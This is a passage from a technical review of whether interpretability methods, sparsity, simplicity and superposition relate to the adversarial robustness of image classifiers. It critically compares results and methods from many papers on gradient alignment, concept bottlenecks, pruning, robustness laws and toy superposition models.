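The gradient's direction matters because gradients of the same size can be well or poorly aligned with the image. In the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 weights, the same l∞ attack easily reversed the score when the gradient was poorly aligned with the image but barely changed it when the gradient was well aligned.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two effects. Their loss is

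H − λ_d cos(g, I) + λ_m‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the correct class's score, I is a target saliency map, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. For most targets they averaged a network's gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image, a technique called SmoothGrad, and set values close to the map's average to zero.

The experiments used large WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with 40 steps of PGD. One control only penalized the size of the gradients. Another used target maps with their pixels shuffled, which kept the original values but removed the picture.

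| Training | Clean | l∞ 4/255 | l∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Size penalty only | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Shuffled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial (l2, budget 80/255) | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

The networks in the four rows between ordinary and adversarial training have similar clean accuracy, so their robustness can be compared fairly. Small gradients account for most of the robustness at 4/255, and what the map shows adds another 14 to 17 points. Gradient size can't explain those extra points, because the size penalty gave smaller gradients than the robust maps did.

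It is harder to tell what the picture itself contributes. The useful maps came from an adversarially trained network and may only have transferred information about which patterns are robust. Maps from an ordinary network, processed in the same way, were no better than shuffled ones. Noack and colleagues argue that readability must also help, because the smoothed maps worked better than the raw gradients of the same robust network (46.6% against 39.9% at 4/255). But smoothing may instead have helped by giving a more accurate estimate of what the robust network responds to.

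The exact figures are open to doubt because Noack and colleagues averaged accuracy over three random restarts of their attack, whereas a stricter test counts an image as misclassified if any restart succeeds. Adversarial training still gave higher clean and robust accuracy, and they don't propose their method as a practical defence because it needs an adversarially trained network.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided this circularity by taking their targets from sources with no adversarial training. Their loss is designed to align the gradient of every class score with a target direction, regardless of the gradient's length. The best targets came from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step and so learns which changes make a noisy image more realistic. Subtracting the change it predicts for images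 in general from the change it predicts for one class gives a direction that makes the image look more like that class.

Their tests used AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5 and an l∞ budget of 8/255 (4/255 for STL, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images). The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained against l∞ attacks.

| Data and network | Training | Clean | l2 | l∞ |
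|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Aligned gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| | Adversarial | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | Aligned gradients | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| | Adversarial | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Aligned gradients | 74.8% | 66.0% | 43.5% |
| | Adversarial | 54.9% | 46.3% | 28.3% |

None of these pairs is matched on clean accuracy. Adversarial training does better on every measure with the ResNet on CIFAR-10, while training for aligned gradients does much better on STL, where the shortage of data hurts adversarial training. The gains persisted under a strong standard attack, so simple gradient masking is unlikely to explain them. Ganz and colleagues also added their loss to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Robust accuracy against l∞ attacks rose from 43.5% to 45.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

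The targets need not be very interpretable. When one arbitrary training image r represented each class, so that the target at an input x was r − x, the ResNet still kept 46.6% accuracy under the l2 attack. This target is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², so training toward it pushes the network to score each class by its distance from r. Distance-based scores change gradually, which may explain more of the gain in robustness than any resemblance to human perception.

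A small experiment suggests another mechanism. Ganz and colleagues trained two networks on points along the line x₂ = 2x₁ in the plane, one ordinarily and one to align its gradients with chosen targets. Both classified every test point correctly, but a PGD attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the other's only to 75.5%. The target gradients all pointed along the line, so training suppressed the second network's response to movement off it. Melamed and colleagues showed that ordinary training leaves networks open to attack in such directions, in which the data do not vary.

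### Keeping the explanation stable

Other methods train the network to keep its explanation the same when an attacker perturbs the input, whether or not a person can read that explanation. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) does this with class activation maps, which divide a class's score among the areas of the image. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and another class scores 1. To change the answer, an attacker must close the gap of 4. Each map adds up to its class's score (apart from a scaling factor), so the two maps together must change by at least 4. If training keeps the change below 4 for every perturbation within the budget, no attack can succeed.

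This argument links robustness to stable maps because the maps add up to the scores. It would apply equally to maps that nobody could interpret. It also requires stable maps for both classes. A version that stabilised only the correct class's map kept 12.5% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, compared with 79.0% for the full method. The training also runs an attack on each example to find the perturbation that changes the maps most, so it closely resembles adversarial training.

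On CIFAR-10, under 200 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, the network trained with the full method had 27.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 17.0%. Their clean accuracies were 73.5% and 72.0%. The baseline was weak, since Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 46% at this budget. Boopathy and colleagues tested only 200 images, so each figure has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. Accuracy fell as they increased the budget and the number of steps, which is evidence against gradient masking. But their undefended network kept 6% accuracy at every budget from 6/255 to 10/255, where a strong attack normally leaves 0%, so their attack was missing some adversarial examples.

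Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, used LIME explanations during training. Their method flags pixels as spurious if their LIME importance is high for the trained network but not for a reference network, if their gradients are large, or if their importance varies under small perturbations. It masks those pixels, penalises their gradients and adds one-step adversarial examples to the loss. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 rose from 44.1% to 71.4%, and on CIFAR-100 from 23.1% to 42.0%.

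Those figures compare the full method with an unrefined network. Adversarial examples and gradient penalties both improve robustness without LIME, so the comparison doesn't show what the explanations added. The attack also looks weak. The unrefined network kept 44.1% at about 2.5/255, whereas Croce and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 9.0% at 2/255, though its architecture was different.

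The theory also has a gap. Its bound on the smallest successful perturbation leaves out the flagged pixels because their gradients are small after training, but an l∞ attack works by adding up thousands of small contributions.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model might ignore irrelevant changes in its input, because its answer depends only on its named concepts. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested this on networks that rate the emotions in film music. Their concept network predicts seven musical qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and computes eight emotion ratings from them with a linear layer. They compared it with two black-box networks. One predicts the ratings directly, and the other has the same seven-neuron bottleneck but was not trained on the concepts, which controls for the architecture. They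 also used adversarial training on versions of both black boxes, and trained every network from ten random starting points.

The attack raised the prediction error of the two black boxes far more than that of the concept network, which was about as robust as the adversarially trained networks. The control was as fragile as the other black box, so the narrow layer alone does not explain the difference. On clean music, all five networks had an average error between 0.10 and 0.11. The correlation with human ratings was 0.67 for the concept network, 0.73 and 0.70 for the black boxes, and 0.67 and 0.66 for their adversarially trained versions. The concept network and the adversarially trained networks were therefore similarly accurate, which makes their robustness fair to compare, but the concept network's correlation was somewhat lower than that of the black boxes.

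However, only the concept network learned from an extra dataset of 5,000 annotated music snippets. The emotion dataset has 360 excerpts, and more data alone could have made the network more robust. Separating the effect of the concepts from that of the extra data would take a control network that learns less meaningful labels from the same snippets. The attack was also crude. Its step size was twice the budget, so each step could only put an input value at one end or the other of its allowed range.

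Attackers can also target concepts. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) described attacks that erase concepts from a model's prediction or introduce absent ones, and a form of adversarial training that defends against them. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measured how much concept values have to change to alter a model's answer. The model classified 15 bird species from 312 visual attributes, each with a value between 0 and 1. The average l2 distance to a different answer was 0.46, compared with 1 for switching a single attribute from absent to present.

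A training penalty that favors larger distances raised the average distance to 14.3 and lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 70.2%. Sridhar's abstract reports a distance above 4,200 and an accuracy loss within 2.2%, but these come from different settings, and accuracy was 61.6% at the setting with a distance above 4,200. Two sets of 312 values between 0 and 1 can be at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart, so no input could cause a change in the thousands.

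The 0.46 is a distance between concept values, but an attacker can change only pixels. How much the pixels must change depends on how sharply the concept predictor responds to them. Any network with a linear final layer has a similar weak point, and Sridhar compared concept models only with each other. The study therefore shows that naming the concepts does not protect a model, but it does not show that a concept model is more fragile than a black box.

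In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two classifiers with the same ResNet-50 backbone, one of them a concept model. They perturbed images through a generator, either by shifting its internal code slightly or by switching named concepts on and off, and counted how often each classifier's prediction changed. On photographs of 200 bird species, the concept model's predictions changed more often at every perturbation size, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant only when five concepts were switched. On ten everyday classes, both models were almost perfectly stable.

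These perturbations were random, so they are a poor test of robustness to a deliberate attacker. Zhang and colleagues therefore also computed guarantees with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an input many times and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and the winning class gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the majority answer provably stays the same for any change shorter than 0.128. The concept model's guarantees were stronger or weaker than the standard classifier's, depending on the classes and the number of concepts.

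They use this to reconcile earlier findings. A 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues, which measured the robustness of the final answer, reported that concept bottlenecks helped against weak and moderate attacks. Work that found concept models fragile had measured the concepts instead. An attack can change a model's concepts without changing its answer, leaving the answer robust but the explanation wrong.

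### Prototypes and aligned weights

Prototype-based networks classify an image by comparing its parts with typical parts learned from the training data. *Birds look like cars* (2025) is an adversarial analysis of such networks, including PIP-Net and ProtoViT. It could not test those two on standard robustness benchmarks because no versions trained on ImageNet existed, and it calls this the biggest obstacle to progress. It also argues that a prototype network can look interpretable without being interpretable, and that concept bottlenecks look more robust in principle because designers can control how many concepts they use. The mixed results on concept bottlenecks give limited support to that expectation.

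B-cos networks change the basic unit of computation. An ordinary neuron's weighted sum equals ‖w‖‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights w and the input x. *COMIX* (2025), which explains images through prototypes, gives the B-cos version as

‖w‖‖x‖ |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ).

With B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces half the output of an ordinary linear neuron, so a neuron can respond strongly only if its weights line up with the input. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the data. For any input, the whole network reduces to a single linear map. In the ImageNet experiments of *B-cos Networks* (2022), this map explained the network better than any of the tested after-the-fact methods explained conventional networks.

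There is also a theoretical reason to expect some robustness. For inputs of length 1 at less than 90 degrees to the weight vector, a B-cos unit computes the same function as Min and Vidal's pReLU with p = B, so their robustness guarantee might carry over. But the guarantee requires p above 2 and data in tight, perpendicular clusters, which photographs do not form.

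## Does a simpler network resist attacks better?

Moderate simplification can make a network somewhat more robust, but very simple networks are usually fragile or inaccurate. To change an answer, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, which takes a perturbation at least as long as the score divided by the steepest slope nearby. Simplifying a network can make the slope gentler, but it can also leave the network unable to bend its decision boundary around the data, which then runs close to some inputs. The result depends on what the simplification removes and how much.

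### Sparse linear classifiers

A linear classifier has one linear region, no hidden neurons and no curvature, but it can still be very fragile, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with a classifier of 3s and 7s. Setting some weights to zero helps against l∞ attacks but not l2 attacks, because the distance to the boundary is |w · x|/‖w‖₁ in l∞ and |w · x|/‖w‖₂ in l2.

Suppose an input has 100 strong values of 0.5 and 900 weak values of 0.03, and each weight equals the value it multiplies. The score is 25.8, the l∞ distance is 0.34 and the l2 distance is 5.08. Removing the 900 weak weights lowers the score to 25. The l∞ distance rises to 0.5 because the attacker can no longer add up many small contributions, while the l2 distance falls slightly to 5.00.

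Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. Accuracy under a one-step l∞ attack improved, but the average l2 distance fell slightly after the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001.

### Removing weights from deep networks

In deep networks, Guo and colleagues found that pruning increased robustness to both kinds of attack, up to a threshold. They give a partial explanation: removing weights at random lowers an upper bound on the network's average slope. The bound ignores the score, which pruning can also lower. Beyond the threshold, robustness fell, sometimes before accuracy on clean images did. They also tested two very sparse digit classifiers that were already available online:

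| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under one-step l∞ attack | Average l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| | 98.21% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| | 99.07% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Penalising neuron activity instead of removing weights produced the same rise and fall in accuracy under attack. In LeNet-300-100, this accuracy was 28.6% when 45% of the neurons feeding the last layer were off, 39.9% when 76% were off and 21.0% when 95% were off. Accuracy on clean digits stayed within 0.3 points, so a clean test set would not have revealed the drop in robustness.

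These gains are small compared with those from adversarial training. The one-step attack could change each pixel by at most 0.1, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier kept 89% accuracy against much stronger attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Guo and colleagues also did not test against PGD, so their figures probably overstate robustness.

Other pruning studies report conflicting results. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites work in which "lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks found by repeated pruning and retraining, had higher adversarial accuracy than the full network, even with up to about 96% of the weights removed. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites one study in which heavily pruning the smallest weights substantially reduced robustness and another in which removing whole structures improved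 it. The paper suggests that the results depend on what is pruned, when, and whether training is adversarial.

### Pruning a network that is already robust

Many methods aim to preserve robustness by combining pruning with adversarial training. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor et al., 2024) surveyed 26 of them, found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, and re-tested the available methods under the same conditions. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for four ways of pruning a ResNet-18.

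| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| FlyingBird | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| RADMM | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| PwoA | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |

HARP kept a ResNet-18 robust with roughly 110,000 of its about 11 million weights. With PwoA, robust accuracy fell by 16 points between 90% and 99% sparsity, so sparsity alone doesn't determine robustness. Piras and colleagues stress that the number of weights removed from each layer matters. These results also aren't evidence that pruning improves robustness, since Yu and colleagues' dense ReLU network of the same type reached 51.4% robust accuracy, although with a more elaborate training method.

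Removing whole filters, the small sets of weights that a convolutional layer applies across an image, usually reduced robust accuracy more than removing single weights. With 90% removed, HARP's robust accuracy was 41.6% for filters and 45.4% for single weights. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. Networks that are easy to compress in this structured way concentrate their weight in a few neurons or directions, and an attacker can exploit those directions.

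Suppose a layer stretches each of 100 perpendicular directions by a factor of 1. If training concentrates the same total squared weight in four directions, the layer stretches each of those by a factor of 5, so a perturbation along one of them moves the layer's output five times as far. Barsbey and colleagues found that this weakness of compressible networks persisted under adversarial training and did not depend on how the networks became compressible. The effect depends on the total squared weight staying the same, so shrinking all the weights could offset it.

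Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers are the most direct test case for readable networks, but there appears to be no published measurement of their adversarial robustness. The result is hard to predict from pruning studies. The sparsest transformers keep a smaller share of their weights than the digit classifiers that pruning made more fragile, but they were trained to be sparse rather than compressed from a dense network.

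### Enough neurons to bend the boundary

Adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training. A small example shows why. Suppose there are two positive points at (−3, 1) and (3, 1) and a negative point at (0, 0). The horizontal line x₂ = 0.5 separates them, but an attacker can cross it by changing each coordinate by at most 0.5. No straight line does better, because the midpoint of the positive points, (0, 1), is 1 away from the negative point.

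A network with one hidden ReLU neuron can only draw a straight boundary, so it has the same limit. Two neurons are enough to compute

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − 1.5 = |x₁| − 1.5,

which is 1.5 at both positive points and −1.5 at the negative one. Its l∞ distance to the boundary is 1.5 at every point, three times as far.

Training the one-neuron network against attacks of size 1 can make it robustly right on at most two of the three points, which it can achieve by answering "positive" everywhere. Mądry and colleagues saw similar behavior in convolutional networks for handwritten digits. They began with a tiny network and repeatedly doubled its size. The small versions always predicted the same class when trained against PGD, although ordinary training made them accurate.

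Making a network larger without adversarial training seems to do little for its robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks with ordinary training resisted one-step attacks better. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports a similar gain from wider layers against attacks based on the loss gradient, but the wider networks were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by solving a different optimisation problem.

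### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general lower bound on size. It concerns the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of a function anywhere. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d input values each, then, up to logarithmic factors and the amount of noise,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

The proof first bounds the chance that one fixed function fits all n examples. When the input dimension d is high, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost every random input. To fit random labels of +1 and −1, it must be near 1 at many inputs and near −1 at many others, and at least one of these is improbable. The chance of a fit is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). For N candidate functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times this bound. A model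 with p parameters corresponds to roughly eᵖ distinct candidates, so a fit is likely only if p is at least about nd/L².

Keeping the slope constant therefore takes about nd parameters, while fitting the data alone takes about n. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, nd is about 154 million. With only n parameters, the slope must be about √d somewhere. On inputs of length 1, a score of 1 could then fall to 0 within a distance of 1/√d, the scale at which random networks fail.

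The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The parameters are no larger than some polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs come from a distribution, such as a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, on which smooth functions stay close to their average (a property called isoperimetry).
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise level.

Without noise, a small, smooth function might be perfectly accurate. The conclusion also doesn't apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level, which is consistent with the evidence of robust overfitting.

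It is uncertain how closely real images match these assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with Mądry and colleagues' digit classifiers, whose robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Digit images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer ways, and an effective dimension of 15 to 150 puts nd between 1 and 10 million. The same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the theorem concerns l2 slopes and the experiments used l∞ attacks.

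Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry and the limit on parameter size, but its bound grows only like n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, keeps the original rate for data with heavier tails and for dependent samples, but both extensions require the number of parameters to be small relative to the number of examples.

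Size does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a proof that random-feature models, which train only their last layer, stay fragile at any size. He also describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues that bounds the average distance to the decision boundary instead of the slope, because a steep slope need not occur near real inputs. That distance is at most of order p/(n√d), so keeping the boundary a constant distance away takes at least about n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.8 million, far fewer than 154 million.

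### What pruning does to the parameter count

The size bound seems to conflict with networks that stay robust after losing 99% of their weights. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) resolve part of the conflict in *No Free Prune*. They prove that the bound still holds, up to logarithmic factors, if we replace p with the number of remaining weights plus the information that the choice of which weights to keep carries about the training data.

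In pruning a million weights to 50,000, the choice of which to keep can carry up to about 286,000 bits of information. A pattern chosen before training carries little information about the data, so the pruned network really is small. This is consistent with the finding that methods that prune before training usually perform worse than those that prune afterwards. The explanation fits adversarial pruning only loosely, since PwoA prunes after training and still loses much of its robustness.

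### The two-layer conjecture

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem grew out of a sharper conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020). They conjectured that if a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and weights of any size fits n random labels, its slope must be at least of order √(n/m). A smooth fit would therefore need about one neuron per example. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem does not settle the conjecture because it assumes a limit on the size of the weights, which they showed is necessary for networks with three layers.

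*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise linear activation, up to one logarithmic factor. The proof uses the fact that each hidden neuron adds a crease to the function along a hyperplane, where the slope jumps. Creases on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, because most points on one are not on the other. If the slope is at most L on both sides of a crease, the jump is at most 2L. Any such network can therefore be rewritten with bounded weights, however large the original weights are, and Shmalo then counts functions instead of weight settings.

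The exact bound without the logarithm is still open, as is the general case for smooth activations, which have no creases. Shmalo also proved a version that replaces the number of neurons with the number of distinct creases, k. Up to constants and the logarithm, a network with 500 creases that fits 50,000 noisy labels must have a slope of at least about 10 somewhere. So having fewer linear regions makes these networks steeper if they must fit noise.

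### Linear regions near the data

A network could have many linear regions overall but few near each input. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measured the number near each input during ordinary training by moving a short distance both ways along 25 random perpendicular directions and counting the neurons whose on-off state differed among the resulting points. The count usually fell at first, rose while the network learned to fit the training data, and fell again long after test accuracy had levelled off. In the last phase, the region borders moved away from the data and gathered around the decision boundary.

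Accuracy under PGD attacks rose during the final fall in the number of linear regions near the data. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 digits, both changes began after about 10,000 steps. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack almost equaled clean accuracy after 200,000 steps. Humayun and colleagues also connect this to interpretability. Each region has its own set of active neurons, so fewer regions near the data mean fewer distinct circuits to explain.

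The robustness figures are hard to believe. The smallest perturbation budget in these experiments was 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, and a strong attack of that size normally reduces an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to zero. Humayun and colleagues used only 10 PGD steps on CIFAR-10, and long training keeps raising the network's output scores, so at least part of the late robustness may be gradient masking. The effect also disappeared or came much later with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity and is standard in ResNets.

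*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) still treats the link between region density and robustness as an open question. Humayun and colleagues' experiments don't include adversarial training, so they don't show how it affects region density. The closest evidence is Croce and colleagues' penalty on small regions, which made robustness easier to prove but did not make the networks harder to attack.

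A network's simplicity can also be measured by counting the regions of input space in which the predicted class stays the same. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, counted such regions along lines between training images. Networks with fewer regions had a smaller gap between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.93 across three architectures. This links a simpler decision boundary to better generalisation, but does not measure robustness.

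### Decision trees and risk scores

A decision tree is simple for people to check because each step compares one feature with a threshold. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) asked when a tree can be small, accurate and robust. They call data r-separated if examples with different labels are at least 2r apart in l∞. For such data with d features, each between −1 and 1, there is a tree of depth at most 6d/r that classifies every training example correctly and is robust around each one.

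Such a tree can be shallow but enormous, since its size can double with each level. Moshkovitz and colleagues proved that some well-separated data require an enormous tree. In one example, every feature is −1 or 1 and the label depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. With 30 features, a tree needs more than 10 million nodes to reach even 51% accuracy.

Stronger assumptions allow smaller models. If a linear classifier separates the data with a margin γ, there is an accurate tree whose size does not depend on the number of features. This tree may not be robust, because a tiny change to the feature tested at the root can send an input into a different subtree. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore used risk scores, which add up points for conditions such as "age at least 75" and compare the total with a threshold.

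BBM-RS first orients every feature so that higher values favour a positive prediction. It then lowers every feature of the positive training examples by τ, raises every feature of the negative ones by τ, and fits a risk score. If the model still classifies a lowered example as positive, no attack of size τ on the original can change the prediction, because every attacked feature is at least as high as the lowered one. The same argument works in reverse for negative examples. The method guarantees robustness at radius γ/2.

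The guaranteed radius is often tiny on real data. On a breast cancer dataset, γ was 0.0003 even with the 3% of examples that prevented linear separation removed. The measured distances were much larger. Across 13 tabular datasets, BBM-RS was the most robust method on 11 and had the fewest parameters on nine. On email spam data, its scores averaged 5.6 terms and its l∞ distance averaged 0.05, while ordinary trees averaged 154 nodes and a distance that rounds to zero. However, BBM-RS was only 79% accurate on that data, compared with 92% for the trees.

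On six of the datasets all features are binary, so any tree with its thresholds at 0.5 has a distance of 0.5, and we can learn little about the method from its robustness there. Simplicity can also reduce a model to a near-constant answer, as with Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks. On diabetes data, the risk score used about two conditions and withstood larger changes than the other models, but its accuracy was 65%, the same as always giving the more common answer.

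## Does superposition explain both the fragility and the opacity of networks?

Superposition, in which a network represents features along overlapping directions, could explain why networks are both fragile and opaque. The overlap makes a network's internal features hard to separate, because a single neuron mixes several unrelated ones. It also lets an attacker disturb one feature by slightly changing the many that overlap with it. Small artificial networks do behave this way, but the evidence in real networks is indirect, and researchers who measure superposition differently disagree about how adversarial training affects it.

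### Storing 100 features in 20 dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied an artificial network whose features are known in advance. Each input x lists the values of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m hidden values, Wx, and tries to rebuild x with the same weights:

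x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. The dot product of columns i and j determines the interference, which is how much of feature j leaks into the output for feature i.

In the smallest example, two features share one hidden value, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The input (0.8, 0) gives totals of 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU sets the second to zero, so the output matches the input. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives 0.3 and −0.3, and the output (0.3, 0) is wrong for both features. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, both are present in one input in 400, so sharing rarely causes errors. Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on dense features stored only as many as they had dimensions. Networks trained on sparse features stored more, at first in opposite pairs like this one. Superposition depends on the ReLU, because a linear network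 never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) uses a version with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden values. If such a network stores all 100 features as directions of length 1, the directions must overlap considerably. The 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW has rank at most 20 and its diagonal adds up to 100, so its squared entries must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal contributes 100, so the squares of the other 9,900 entries, which are the overlaps between features, must add up to at least 400. A typical overlap is therefore at least about 0.2.

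Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.2, positive or negative, with each of the other 99, and its bias is −0.2. When one other feature is present at full strength, it adds at most 0.2 to the first feature's output, and the bias cancels it. The bias also lowers the first feature's own value by 0.2, which trained networks offset with slightly larger weights.

### Interference that adds up

An attacker can change all 99 other features by 0.02, each in the direction that raises the output. Each change leaks 0.004, a fiftieth of the 0.2 that the bias suppresses. Together the leaks add up to 0.396, so the network outputs 0.196 for a feature that is absent. If the changes had random signs, the leaks would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.04, and the output would stay at zero.

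This perturbation has length 0.2. In a network with a separate dimension for every feature, no perturbation of that length could move an output by more than 0.2, so when the feature is absent in this example, the bias cancels the advantage the attacker gains from superposition. When the feature is present, the ReLU is already on and the bias gives no protection. Reversing the perturbation's signs then lowers the output by 0.396, about twice as much as without superposition. If n features overlap evenly in m dimensions, the best l2 attack moves an active output by √(n/m) times the perturbation's length, or 2.2 times for 100 features in 20 dimensions. The squared error grows in proportion to n/m.

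As in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, thousands of tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Superposition adds a reason why the output would respond to so many irrelevant features. When features are sparse, letting them share directions lowers the training loss, so even unlimited training data would not remove the weakness.

Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were off 99% of the time, which masked the gradient, so Elhage and colleagues calculated the best attack directly from WᵀW. They hesitated to say how much of the fragility of real networks superposition explains, since other theories account for adversarial examples without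 it.

### Changing one and measuring the other

Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions. They varied superposition by training 30 toy networks on data of different sparsity, from features present in every input to features each present 10% of the time. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and the correlation was about 0.99 under the calculated attack. Networks that stored their features in opposite pairs were an exception to the trend. They were less vulnerable than their neighbours, and nobody has explained why.

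Making the data sparser also changes the inputs that the attacker starts from. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparse networks look more robust than they are, because fewer ReLUs are on. The true effect would then be larger than the measured one.

To test the reverse direction, Gorton and Lewis trained new toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks and about half the average overlap. Adversarial training does not easily remove all superposition. In a brief earlier experiment, Elhage and colleagues needed perturbations 80% as long as the input to do so. Gorton and Lewis's adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the number of features per dimension does not determine robustness even in toy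 networks.

Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in real networks, because the true features are unknown and they had no way to change superposition directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of four stages in each of four ResNet-18s that others had trained on ImageNet, one normally and three against l2 attacks of increasing size. With the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. A layer with more overlapping features should be harder to reconstruct, so they interpreted the lower error as a sign of less superposition.

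Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would lower the error, but concentrating a model's internal activity in fewer directions should also lower it, whether or not the features overlap less. Elimadi's GPT-2 study also found lower reconstruction error after adversarial training, and the variance of internal activity fell off more steeply from one direction to the next in models trained against stronger attacks.

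Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features that clean and attacked images activated. In the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated an average of 126 features and PGD examples activated 351, as expected if attacks work by disturbing many features at once. However, a one-step attack raised the count only to 128. An autoencoder fitted to ordinary activity may also use more features than necessary to describe unusual activity.

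They argue more broadly that superposition accounts for facts that otherwise need separate explanations. It would explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy, since a network whose features no longer share directions can represent fewer of them. It would also explain how Ilyas and colleagues' network learned from mislabelled adversarial images, because the perturbations would consist of small amounts of many genuine features.

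### Attacks that follow the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, the overlaps between features should predict which perturbation succeeds. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a small classifier that compresses its inputs into m hidden values and computes k class scores from them. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence, so it can be recomputed after an attack.

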